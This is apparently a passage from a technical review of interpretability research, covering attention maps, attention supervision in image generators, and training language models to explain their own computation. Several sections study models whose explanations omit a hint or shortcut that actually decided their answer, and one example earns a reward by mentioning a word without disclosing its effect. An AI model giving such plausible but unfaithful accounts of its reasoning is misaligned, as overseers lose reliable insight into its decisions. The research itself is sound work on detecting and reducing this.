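Raw attention weights can mislead partly because they don't reflect the size of the value vectors, which hold the information that attention moves. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Kobayashi and colleagues corrected for this by taking into account the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the hidden state, while a smaller weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Sparse attention leaves fewer vectors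 to check, but their sizes still need checking.

Another complication is the residual stream, the running hidden state that each layer adds to, which is unrelated to the residual of a concept layer. It carries information from layer to layer at the same position without any attention edge. By the time a late head reads the position of "large", that position may also hold information from earlier words. In the example, the features that made the heads attend there included some related to "opposite" as well as "large". A reader who saw only five edges from "large" would miss "opposite", the word that makes the model reverse the meaning.

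The MLPs then transform the information that attention moves, and Draye and colleagues leave them dense. A sparse attention map can show that information about a person's name reached the end of a sentence, but not how an MLP used it to retrieve a fact about that person. Their feature analysis covers some of this, but it approximates the MLPs and holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed when calculating influence. Its results could be wrong for an edit large enough to change those steps.

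The circuit experiments are better evidence of faithfulness than the attention maps, because they intervene on the model. They are also less likely to find accidental circuits than the pruning that Drori criticised, since they rank components one at a time instead of searching for a combination that works. But Draye and colleagues tried two ways of freezing the other components and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They also didn't use the circuits to predict mistakes on new kinds of input, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did for nested brackets. Draye and colleagues write that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

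## Supervising attention and attribution maps in image generators

In a text-to-image model, it is obvious where a word's attention should go, whereas in a language model this is hard to say in advance. The word "cat" refers to something with an outline in the picture, so training can push the word's attention inside that outline.

### Why a cross-attention map looks like an explanation

Stable Diffusion and similar models remove noise from a compressed version of the image, a grid in which each position represents a small patch. In a cross-attention layer, each position has a weight for every token in the prompt, and these weights sum to one. The attention map for "cat" is the grid of that token's weights at every position.

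*FastComposer* (Xiao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes each cross-attention weight as the amount of information that flows from a word to a position in the image, and cites earlier research which found that cross-attention governs an image's layout. According to *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used cross-attention maps to diagnose text-to-image models, reasoning that a word with more attention at a pixel contributes more to that pixel.

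The attention weights help compute the image, so they meet the nativeness condition. But the model has many layers and attention heads, and it runs dozens of times to produce one image, computing new attention weights each time. The map people look at usually averages many of these weights, and no part of the model uses that average.

### TokenCompose

Wang, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *TokenCompose*, observed that the attention maps for different nouns often fail to focus on their own objects. They blame this for models' common failure to include everything in a prompt, especially things that rarely appear together. The denoising loss measures how well the model estimates the noise given the whole prompt, so it doesn't directly train the model to match each word to its part of the picture.

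TokenCompose adds two losses that compare each noun's map with a mask of the object. The token-level loss is

L_token = (1/N) Σ_i (1 − Σ_{u∈B_i} A_{i,u} / Σ_u A_{i,u})²

Here N is the number of nouns, A_{i,u} is the attention that position u gives to noun i (averaged over heads), and B_i is the set of positions inside the noun's mask. If 60% of a word's attention falls inside its object's mask, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. At 90% it is 0.01.

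This loss doesn't depend on where in the mask the attention falls. A map for "cat" that covers only the left ear has a loss of zero, and Wang and colleagues found that training on this loss alone did crowd the attention into parts of objects. The pixel-level loss counteracts this by treating each position as a yes-or-no question:

L_pixel = −mean over i, u of [M_{i,u} log A_{i,u} + (1 − M_{i,u}) log(1 − A_{i,u})]

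M_{i,u} is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Before averaging, a position on the cat that gives "cat" a weight of 0.2 adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss, while a position on the sofa with the same weight adds only 0.22. Fully minimising the loss would require a weight of 1 inside the mask, which would leave no attention at those positions for "black" in "black cat". Wang and colleagues avoid this by scaling the pixel-level loss, which is meant to prevent the crowding, so that it stays roughly constant during training.

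Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 4,526 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Existing software picked out the nouns and drew the masks, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Training ran for 24,000 steps on one graphics processor. They used an object detector to check whether generated images contained the things in the prompt.

| Training | Both of two objects present | At least three of five present | FID (lower is better) | Overlap of maps with masks |
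|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9% | 50.7% | 20.9 | 0.537 |
| Denoising loss only | 38.0% | 63.2% | 23.0 | 0.541 |
| Denoising and pixel-level | 37.5% | 62.0% | 22.3 | – |
| Denoising and token-level | 49.9% | 71.6% | 20.6 | – |
| All three losses | 52.2% | 76.2% | 20.2 | 0.588 |

The overlap is the area that a map and a human-drawn mask share, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. Wang and colleagues measured it on images that each model had reconstructed.

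Supervising attention slightly improved image quality here, as measured by FID, whereas fine-tuning on the same photographs without the attention losses made it worse. Fine-tuning without those losses (second row of the table) still raised object accuracy by eight points, so about a third of the gain came from the photographs themselves, which often contain several objects. The attention maps barely changed in that case, so a model can get better at combining objects without better-placed attention.

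The attention losses helped less on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a stronger model. With them, 60.1% of images contained both objects, compared with 55.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Images with all five objects remained rare on both models.

### Masks in personalised generation

The same kind of supervision helps when the objects are particular people. FastComposer puts people into new scenes from one reference photograph each. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, and a small network merges this vector with the word for that person in the prompt. When a prompt contained two people, Xiao and colleagues found that each person's token attended to both figures, and the faces blended. They added the loss

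L_loc = mean over people of (average attention outside the mask − average attention inside it)

If a person's token receives an average weight of 0.1 outside the mask and 0.4 inside, the loss is −0.3. Training lowers the loss further by moving the token's attention into the mask. Segmentation software produces the masks, which are required only during training.

Xiao and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 people. They scored each image on the face that looked less like its reference. The loss raised this score from 37.7% to 43.1%, while agreement between image and prompt fell from 25.0% to 24.3%.

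FastComposer's map for a reference person can show where that person's features went, but it can't explain why the person is in a particular position. The model receives only the plain text for roughly the first 20–40% of the denoising steps, while the layout forms, because using the reference photographs from the start makes it copy them and ignore the prompt.

*Break-A-Scene* (Avrahami, Aberman and colleagues, 2023) learns a new token for each object in a single photograph, given a mask for each object. A loss on cross-attention ties each token to its object's mask. According to *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023), the method updates both the token vectors and the model's weights, and trains on random subsets of the objects so that the tokens also work in combination. It has to be trained again for each photograph, unlike FastComposer, which is trained only once.

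*MCGM* (2024) extends Break-A-Scene so that a user can also supply a mask to set an object's pose in the new image. It needs an additional attention loss for this mask. In its example images, a cat and a dog blend into each other when training omits that loss.

### Adjusting attention only during generation

Another group of methods leaves the trained weights alone and steers one image at a time. At each of the early denoising steps, the software computes a loss on the attention maps and changes the noisy latent image z to reduce it:

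z′ = z − α ∂L/∂z

where α is the step size. *A-STAR* (2023) uses a loss that reduces the overlap between the maps for different concepts, such as a bear and a turtle. Attend-and-Excite strengthens the attention to each object that the user names. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it took 25.4 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for TokenCompose, which runs as fast as the original model. Attend-and-Excite was worse at producing both of two objects (45.1%) but better at producing all five objects from COCO's categories (6.0% against 3.3%).

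These methods don't change the model, so they can't make it easier to explain, but they do show some of what the placement of attention achieves. *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and Wu, 2024) compares several methods on the prompt "a purple crown and a blue suitcase". One method aligned the maps for "purple" and "crown", but no crown appeared. Attend-and-Excite produced both objects but made the suitcase purple. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that an object appears only if attention to it stays strong during the first half of denoising, while the alignment of the maps determines which object gets which colour. Their own method therefore adjusts both.

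TokenCompose's token-level loss doesn't depend on how strong a word's attention is. A word whose attention totals 10 over the image, with 6 inside the mask, has the same loss of 0.16 as a word whose attention totals 0.1, with 0.06 inside. Only the pixel-level loss distinguishes them. A reader can't tell them apart if each map's colours are rescaled to the full range.

### Whether a better-placed map explains more

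A mask shows where an object is, but not which words the model used to draw it. Training on masks therefore makes maps more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, as was also the case for attention in language models.

Information about the cat can reach the image by routes that the map for "cat" doesn't show. The text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, is itself a transformer, so tokens after "cat" may already carry information about it. Self-attention can then spread that information between positions in the image. A supervised model could therefore have a perfect map for "cat" and still use other tokens to generate much of the cat.

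The TokenCompose results suggest that supervision changes more than the appearance of the maps. With the same photographs and number of training steps, the attention losses raised object accuracy by 14 points. The model may now rely on each noun to draw its own object, or learning to match masks may have taught it to recognise objects better in general, with the maps as a by-product. Object counts, FID and overlap with masks can't distinguish between these explanations.

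An intervention could test whether an attention map is faithful. The experimenter would generate an image of a cat on a sofa, then generate it again from the same starting noise while blocking attention to the token "cat" at the cat's positions, in every layer and at every step. If the map is faithful, the cat should vanish or change a great deal. Blocking "cat" everywhere else should have little effect, as should blocking other tokens at the cat's positions, except those that describe the cat. If the cat still appears after the first block, the model was using information about it from a source the map doesn't show. Running the test on both the original and the supervised model would show which model's maps better predict the effects of blocking.

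The result would depend on how the experimenter blocks a word. Setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax removes its contribution, whereas removing the word before the softmax redistributes its share of attention to the other tokens. To meet the validity condition, both models would also need some training with attention blocked at random.

### Attention maps in newer diffusion transformers

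Much of the work on attention maps uses early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose denoising network is a U-Net, an older convolutional design. Many later generators use transformers instead. Meng and colleagues tested whether the maps still locate objects in these models. They labelled each pixel of a photograph with the word that scored highest there, then measured how much the labelled regions overlapped with the correct ones. The table gives their results on Pascal VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs.

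| Model | Design | Simple average of maps | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 44.3% | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | 51.1% | 65.6% |
| PixArt-Sigma | transformer | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Flux | transformer | 55.7% | 70.7% |

The maps still locate objects, and Flux's are the best of the four. But stronger generators don't reliably have better maps when the maps are simply averaged. PixArt-Sigma was barely ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and fell behind it once researchers tuned the older model's layer weights by hand (51.1%).

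Meng and colleagues argue that averaging heads and layers equally misrepresents their combined effect, because different heads and layers concentrate on different aspects of an image. They instead give more weight to heads whose output vectors contribute more to the layer's total output, which accounts for the values that attention moves as well as the attention weights. They weight the layers by a related rule.

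The other cause is that special tokens, which mark the start of a prompt or stand for the whole sentence, take most of the attention. Suppose a position on a cat's face gives 0.6 of its attention to a special token, 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "grass", while a position on the lawn gives 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. The weight for "grass" is higher on the cat's face than on the lawn. Dropping the special token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 changes the weight for "grass" to 0.25 on the face and 0.8 on the lawn, so the lawn correctly ranks higher.

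The rescaling makes the map better at locating objects but may make it worse as an explanation, because it discards the token with the most attention even though that token's value is still used to compute the image. The software also multiplies the result by self-attention maps to sharpen the regions, and GPT-4o helps to write prompts that list what is in each photograph. The final map shows how much information about object locations can be recovered from the model's internal states, which is closer to what a probe measures than to an explanation of how the model generates an image.

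*SPDiffusion* (2024) also found that raw cross-attention regions are "often fragmented and inaccurate", especially when a model confuses two concepts. Raw maps therefore seem least reliable in the cases users would most want explained. *SPDiffusion* uses cross-attention only to find a few positions that clearly belong to a concept, then takes the full region from self-attention.

### Separating the maps of latent dimensions

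An ordinary VAE has no prompt and so no cross-attention, but it is possible to compute a map for each dimension of its latent code from gradients. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, start from the feature maps A_k in the encoder's last convolutional layer, each of which records where one visual feature occurs. The map for dimension z_i is

M_i = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

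where α_k is the average gradient of z_i with respect to A_k, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A region is bright if features there push z_i upwards.

Liu and colleagues then train the VAE to keep the maps of different dimensions apart. For two maps M₁ and M₂, the attention disentanglement loss is

L_AD = 2 Σ min(M₁, M₂) / Σ (M₁ + M₂)

with both sums running over all pixels. Identical maps give 1 and maps with no overlap give 0. On an image of two pixels, the maps (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give 2 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.4.

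They added this loss to FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between dimensions, and trained it on dSprites, the collection of 2D shapes that Kim and Mnih had used. The best disentanglement score rose from about 0.82 to about 0.90, while the reconstruction error stayed around 40. Random seeds strongly affect such scores, so part of the difference between these best results may be luck. *Paper Replication*, an entry in a 2020 reproducibility challenge, noted that the released code covered only one experiment, on detecting unusual handwritten digits.

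It is not obvious why the loss should help on this data set. Each image contains one shape, and its size, orientation and position all affect the same outline, so the dimensions that encode them can be expected to depend on the same pixels. The loss may work by stopping two dimensions from using the same visual features, whether or not the true factors occupy separate regions. Disentangled dimensions don't necessarily have separate maps. *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* examines an earlier claim that increasing β in a β-VAE does not make its dimensions differ more in the features they focus on.

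The maps also describe only the encoder, showing which parts of an input image influenced z_i. Finding out how z_i affects the decoder's output requires changing z_i and seeing which pixels of the generated image change.

### Attribution graphs in the training loop

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, go beyond single maps and put a graph of the generator's internal connections into the loss. Their generator is a GAN that produces an image for a given class. Each node of the graph is one channel of a layer, with an importance score based on gradients. An edge connects two channels in neighbouring layers if a small change in the earlier one would alter the later one's importance by more than a threshold, and the edge's weight w_e is the size and sign of that gradient. The added loss is

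L_AG = mean over edges of (w_e(t) − w_e(t−1))²

where t counts training steps. An edge whose weight moves from 0.5 to 0.3 in one step contributes 0.04 before averaging.

The loss, L_AG, is lowest when the graph stays the same from step to step. A graph that misdescribes the generator in the same way at every step has zero loss, so training on L_AG does not ensure that the graph is faithful. The loss also penalises changes to the connections that result from useful learning.

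Two other parts of the system deal with bias. A penalty reduces differences between real and generated images in statistics for groups defined by gender, race and age. A repair step identifies channels whose importance correlates with these statistics and shrinks the weights that feed them. Before a repair, the software shifts the latent dimensions suspected of encoding the bias and checks that the output changes by more than a set amount. This check intervenes on the latent code, but that code feeds the whole generator, so the result doesn't confirm that any particular channel or edge is responsible.

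Mohammad and Bayazıt compare the full system with simpler GANs on two collections of face photographs.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Disparity between groups (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional GAN | 31.2 | 0.168 |
| Conditional GAN | 22.8 | 0.131 |
| Conditional GAN with attention | 18.4 | 0.097 |
| The same with the bias penalty | 15.9 | 0.070 |
| Full system | 12.7 | 0.041 |

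The last row adds the graph loss, the probing and the repair step together, so the table can't show what the graphs contributed. The experiment that removes only the graph loss tests a text classifier rather than an image generator. The classifier's accuracy at detecting toxic text in two collections of online comments falls from 94.1% to 92.6%. Without the loss, the edge weights also vary 2.3 times as much between training steps, but the loss penalises almost exactly this variation.

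The paper's reporting is another reason for caution. Its main claim is a 41% reduction in disparity, which corresponds to the drop from 0.070 to 0.041. In the text, 0.070 is the score of a model without the bias penalty, but in the results table it is the score of the model with the penalty. The paper also lists FID scores of 14 and 16 for the two collections of comments, although FID compares images.

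Mohammad and Bayazıt also score how well their graphs agree with concept graphs drawn by people, and report 0.71 out of 1 for faces. The formula compares the weights of matching edges by cosine similarity. Between two single numbers this can only be 1 or −1, so the score depends on whether the weights have the same sign but not on their sizes. A more direct test would be to block one channel in the generator and check whether the faces change as that channel's edges in the graph predict.

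## Training a language model to describe its own computation

People have to work out what the numbers in attention maps and graphs mean. A language model can instead give its explanation in words, and developers can train it to do so with examples of good explanations. What the model learns depends on where those examples come from.

### Reasons written by people

The first large collections of examples came from people. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which adds human-written reasons to SNLI, the sentence pairs that also appear in the IvRA experiments. WT5, a 2020 model from Google, learned from such data to write an answer followed by a reason. For an input x, an answer y and a human reason e, the loss is

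L = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a fisherman using a cellphone on a boat, and the second a fisherman sleeping on his boat. The right label is "contradiction", and a person might explain that nobody uses a phone while asleep. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut and answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "sleeping". The loss still falls as the model gets better at writing the person's explanation, and it would rise if the model reported the shortcut instead. As in the earlier court example, this training rewards plausible reasons whether or not they are faithful.

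Cheah, Siegel and colleagues make a similar objection to MARIO in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). MARIO, a 2023 method, rewards a reason if it helps an outside judge reach the correct answer, so a persuasive reason can earn the reward even if it leaves out a bias that decided the model's answer.

### Targets measured on the model

The alternative is to run experiments on the model and train on the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, call the model under study the target and train an explainer to answer questions about it. For each question q, an interpretability procedure T examines the target M and produces the correct answer. The explainer learns to write that answer by minimising

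L = −E_q[log p_explainer(T(M, q) | q)]

The loss is still cross-entropy, but a target that relied on a different word would now produce a different training example. Li and colleagues asked three kinds of question.

The first is what a feature represents. A feature is a direction v in the hidden state h, and its activation at a token is the dot product h · v. If v is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". In principle, the best description is the one that lets another language model, the simulator, most accurately predict the feature's activations on new text. Li and colleagues trained the explainer on features from a sparse autoencoder, with descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online collection. A language model had written those descriptions after reading text that activated each feature. The explainer receives a question about the meaning of v, with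 v inserted where a word's embedding would normally go.

The explainer also predicts how replacing an activation affects the target model's answer. For example, the target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers run it on "Rome is the capital of", copy the hidden state at one position from a block of layers, and insert it into the run about Paris. They record whether the answer changes, for example to "Italy". The explainer sees the sentence, the location of the replacement and the inserted vector, and must predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.

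The last question is how the target's answer changes when part of the input is removed. The researchers add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question from MMLU and run the target with and without it. The explainer must predict the target's answer without the hint.

In all three cases, the explainer is a separately tuned model and the target is unchanged, so the training does not affect the quality of the target's output. The explanation is also not used to compute that output, so it fails nativeness and is post hoc by the causal test of Gao, Meng and colleagues. Training can still improve agreement, the match between the explanation and the result of an intervention.

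### What the trained explainers achieved

The next table gives results for features of Llama-3.1-8B, with all scores out of 100. For features left out of training, GPT-4.1-mini scored how closely each new description matched the one from Neuronpedia. The other two columns show how well the simulator could predict activations from the explainer's description, for complete hidden states and for differences between two hidden states, neither of which was included in training.

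| Explainer | New features | Full hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. Llama scored higher than this method, which suggests that the explainer learned to do more than look up stored descriptions. Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features with 0.8% of the training data, whereas Qwen reached 35%.

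Training helps much less on full hidden states. An untrained copy of Llama scored 43.3 there, only about six points below the trained one, though Li and colleagues counted the best of its five attempts. Qwen did worse than the nearest-neighbour method. A hidden state contains many features at once, so a short description may be less adequate.

Li and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-8B as the target model for the two kinds of intervention. In the next table, an explanation counts as correct only if it gives the right answer and correctly states whether that answer has changed.

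| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change the answer, although removing it did so in about two-thirds of the test questions.

### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

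Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computation, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can learn to explain it. Barez and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model can draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. The results only partly support the first claim and do not settle the second.

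The two models most closely related to Llama-3.1-8B described its new features as well as it did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1 against its 76.2. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, and Llama scored 34.5. A model evidently doesn't have to be the target to describe the target's features well, and in the Gemma experiment a related model's better general ability helped more than being the target did.

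Explainers seem to do better when they represent things with vectors similar to the target's. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of each explainer with the target's on the same text. Similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-trained model, 21% for Llama-3.1-70B and almost zero for Qwen. They also tried two ways of translating the target's vectors for the 70-billion-parameter model. On new features, a translation that started from random numbers scored 63.9, and one first fitted to match the two models' hidden states scored 74.1. On full hidden states, the score rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

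*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model has an advantage in explaining its own activations simply because it already works in that vector space, while any other model must first learn a translation. If so, the advantage comes from architecture and is not evidence of introspection. Either way, anyone who needs an explainer should probably start from the target model or a close relative.

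When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation in the intervention tasks, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of the replacement results, compared with 64.0% when it had the activation. Qwen did better without the activation than Llama did with it. Most of the score must therefore come from the text of the question and from whatever Qwen's tuned copy shares with Qwen, such as a tendency to give certain answers.

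Predicting how removing a hint changes a model's answer may need even less access to internal states. The explainer can ignore the hint, answer the question itself and report the result. A tuned copy of Qwen will give Qwen's answers more often than Llama does, which helps it predict them without inspecting how the original answer was produced.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies a more direct form of self-report. The researchers tune a model to state the numerical activation of one of its own neurons at a given token. They identify the neuron by name and don't insert a vector. The "causal bypass" in the title appears to be the same danger, a correct report that doesn't depend on the internal state it describes. A natural remedy would be to change the internal state during training and require the report to change with it.

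Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which sets how random their output is, no better than that of other models. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. In every family tested, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour. Some of these models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but Gemma 3, which produces none, also had this advantage. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trains models on a range of self-prediction tasks and deliberately leaves open what information they use.

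Errors in the labels further complicate the comparison. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score and found that only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. Poor Neuronpedia labels accounted for 43.5%. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label referred to technical terms about algorithms. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The explainer can apparently average out some errors in its training labels, but it would learn any mistake the labelling tool makes consistently.

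### When the explained model changes

Keeping the target model frozen avoids a problem that arises when one model both answers questions and explains its answers. Training that model on explanations changes its weights, which can also change its answers. The explanations may then describe the model as it was before training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this with labels that they never updated. Their loss is

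L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term trains the explanation e. The second penalises changes from the original model's answer probabilities, p₀. Suppose the original Qwen3-8B answers A when a question includes a hint and B when it doesn't, so the label is that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. If the model answers B both times after training, the explanation "the answer would stay B" contradicts the label but correctly describes the trained model.

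With λ = 1, the trained model usually gave the explanation that fitted its new behaviour. When the old and new explanations differed, it favoured the new one 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the second term, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

Guo and colleagues also replaced hidden states at many positions and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the explanation draws on some of the computation behind the answer. However, the match between labels and current behaviour may not be the whole reason, since the results of an experiment with different learning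 rates didn't fit this account. Guo and colleagues suggest that several factors may be necessary.

### Explanations built from the most influential word

A simpler way to get measured explanations is to find the single word that matters most. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replace each word w in a text with a marker for redacted text and calculate

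I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₋w)

where ŷ is the model's prediction and x₋w is the text with the word hidden. If the probability of "negative" for "I hate waking up early" is 0.95 and drops to 0.55 when "hate" is hidden, the influence of "hate" is 0.40.

Doi and colleagues use the most influential word to build three styles of explanation. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it rewrites the text with the word hidden. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word with one that should change the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". They call these explanations pseudo-faithful because measuring the word's influence makes them more likely to be faithful but doesn't guarantee it.

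They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a language model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such explanations and 10,000 examples from its original instruction training. An explanation passed the test if the edit it implied changed the prediction. The table shows the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed before and after training on each task.

| Task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
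|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | 14% → 26% | 11% → 20% | 30% → 60% |
| SNLI | 18% → 30% | 32% → 31% | 24% → 19% |
| News topics | 19% → 28% | 15% → 27% | 5% → 42% |

Across both model sizes, scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on correct task answers without explanations had little effect on faithfulness or made it worse, so most of the gain came from the explanations.

The scores look low partly because hiding one word often can't change a prediction. On sentiment, the words selected by measurement passed the test in only 30% of cases for the larger model and 34% for the smaller one. The trained models scored 26% and 30% on separate texts, which is close to the best they could learn from their labels.

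Doi and colleagues report some large losses in task accuracy, although they describe the change as insignificant. After attribution training, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI, but rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on sentiment. Redaction training left accuracy on news topics almost unchanged.

These losses also make the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If training makes a model's predictions less stable, its answers will change more easily, and the same explanations can pass the test more often. Hiding random words before and after training would help show whether a higher score comes from better explanations or from a less stable model.

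Attribution training transferred modestly to new tasks, but redaction and counterfactual training mostly did not. Training on sentiment raised the attribution score by 7 percentage points on SNLI and 4 on news topics. The model's successful explanations for news included "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks", so it was not just repeating emotional words. Training in one style of explanation often helped with another. For example, a model trained only to name important words also became better at hiding or replacing them.

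### Rewarding the disclosure of what changed an answer

People often want an explanation in full sentences, for which there is no single correct wording. Cheah and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score what the model writes. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record two facts. The influence I is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 if it didn't. The mention M is 1 if the explanation includes the inserted text. The reward is

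r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The model's explanation then earns the reward only if it mentions "secretly". If adding the word had not changed the answer, mentioning it would earn no reward.

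The model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If 4 of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and those four become more likely. When all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Some of the training questions come from e-SNLI, but the reward doesn't use the human-written explanations in that dataset.

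Cheah and colleagues measure faithfulness by Phi-CCT, the correlation over a set of examples between I (whether an insertion changes the answer) and M (whether the model mentions the insertion). Suppose insertions change the answer in 50 examples out of 100. A model that mentions the insertion in 40 of these and in 10 of the other 50 has a Phi-CCT of 0.6. If a model always mentions the insertion, the correlation is undefined, and the paper counts it as zero.

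They trained separate models on random inserted words and on hints about what someone believes, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They then tested each model on held-out questions of the same kind and on two data sets not used in training.

| Model and insertion | Familiar data, before → after | New data, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
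| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar data were large. Only Qwen with hints kept its full gain on new data, although Cheah and colleagues call the transfer consistent. For random words, the correlation on new data stayed close to zero in both models.

They also highlight a score of 0.178 as evidence that training Llama on random words taught it something general that carried over to hints. In their results table, however, 0.178 is the score on random words for the model trained on hints, up from 0.048. The model trained on random words scored only 0.057 on hints. The claimed transfer from random words to the social pressure in hints therefore has little support.

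Supervised training, by contrast, made models better at answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still didn't mention the influence in their ordinary explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to need separate training. The exact scores of the supervised models differ between the paper's text and its table.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure task accuracy, so it is unknown whether this training reduces it. Their influence labels come from the model before training, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final test uses the old or the new model's decisions. This matters because the new model may respond to insertions differently. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. This may reduce the chance of an unrewarded mention, but it gives readers less context.

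The automatic test for a mention is crude. One question asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one of the options changed Llama's answer. The trained Llama then explained that Remy would not worry about directions organised in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation received the full reward because it mentioned the word, but a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed the answer.

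### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers who insert hints or words know which cause to look for, but real errors have causes that nobody has identified. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts. A language model then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and sampling new responses.

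In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program in which the call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15. Training improved predictions about new behaviours, prompts from another source and planted hints, a broader transfer than Cheah and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models make these predictions through privileged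 access to their internal states.

A yes-or-no prediction is of limited use to someone who could try the edit. An open-ended explanation could reveal a cause that the user hadn't considered, but training models to write such explanations gave mixed results. The explanations used as training targets may be partly wrong, since the experiments verify the effects of particular edits and not the whole explanation.

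### A separate assistant that reads the model

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, don't ask the generator to explain itself. They leave it unchanged and train an assistant to answer questions from its hidden states. The assistant has an encoder, which turns each hidden state a into a few active concepts, and a decoder, which reads the concepts and writes the answer:

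a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

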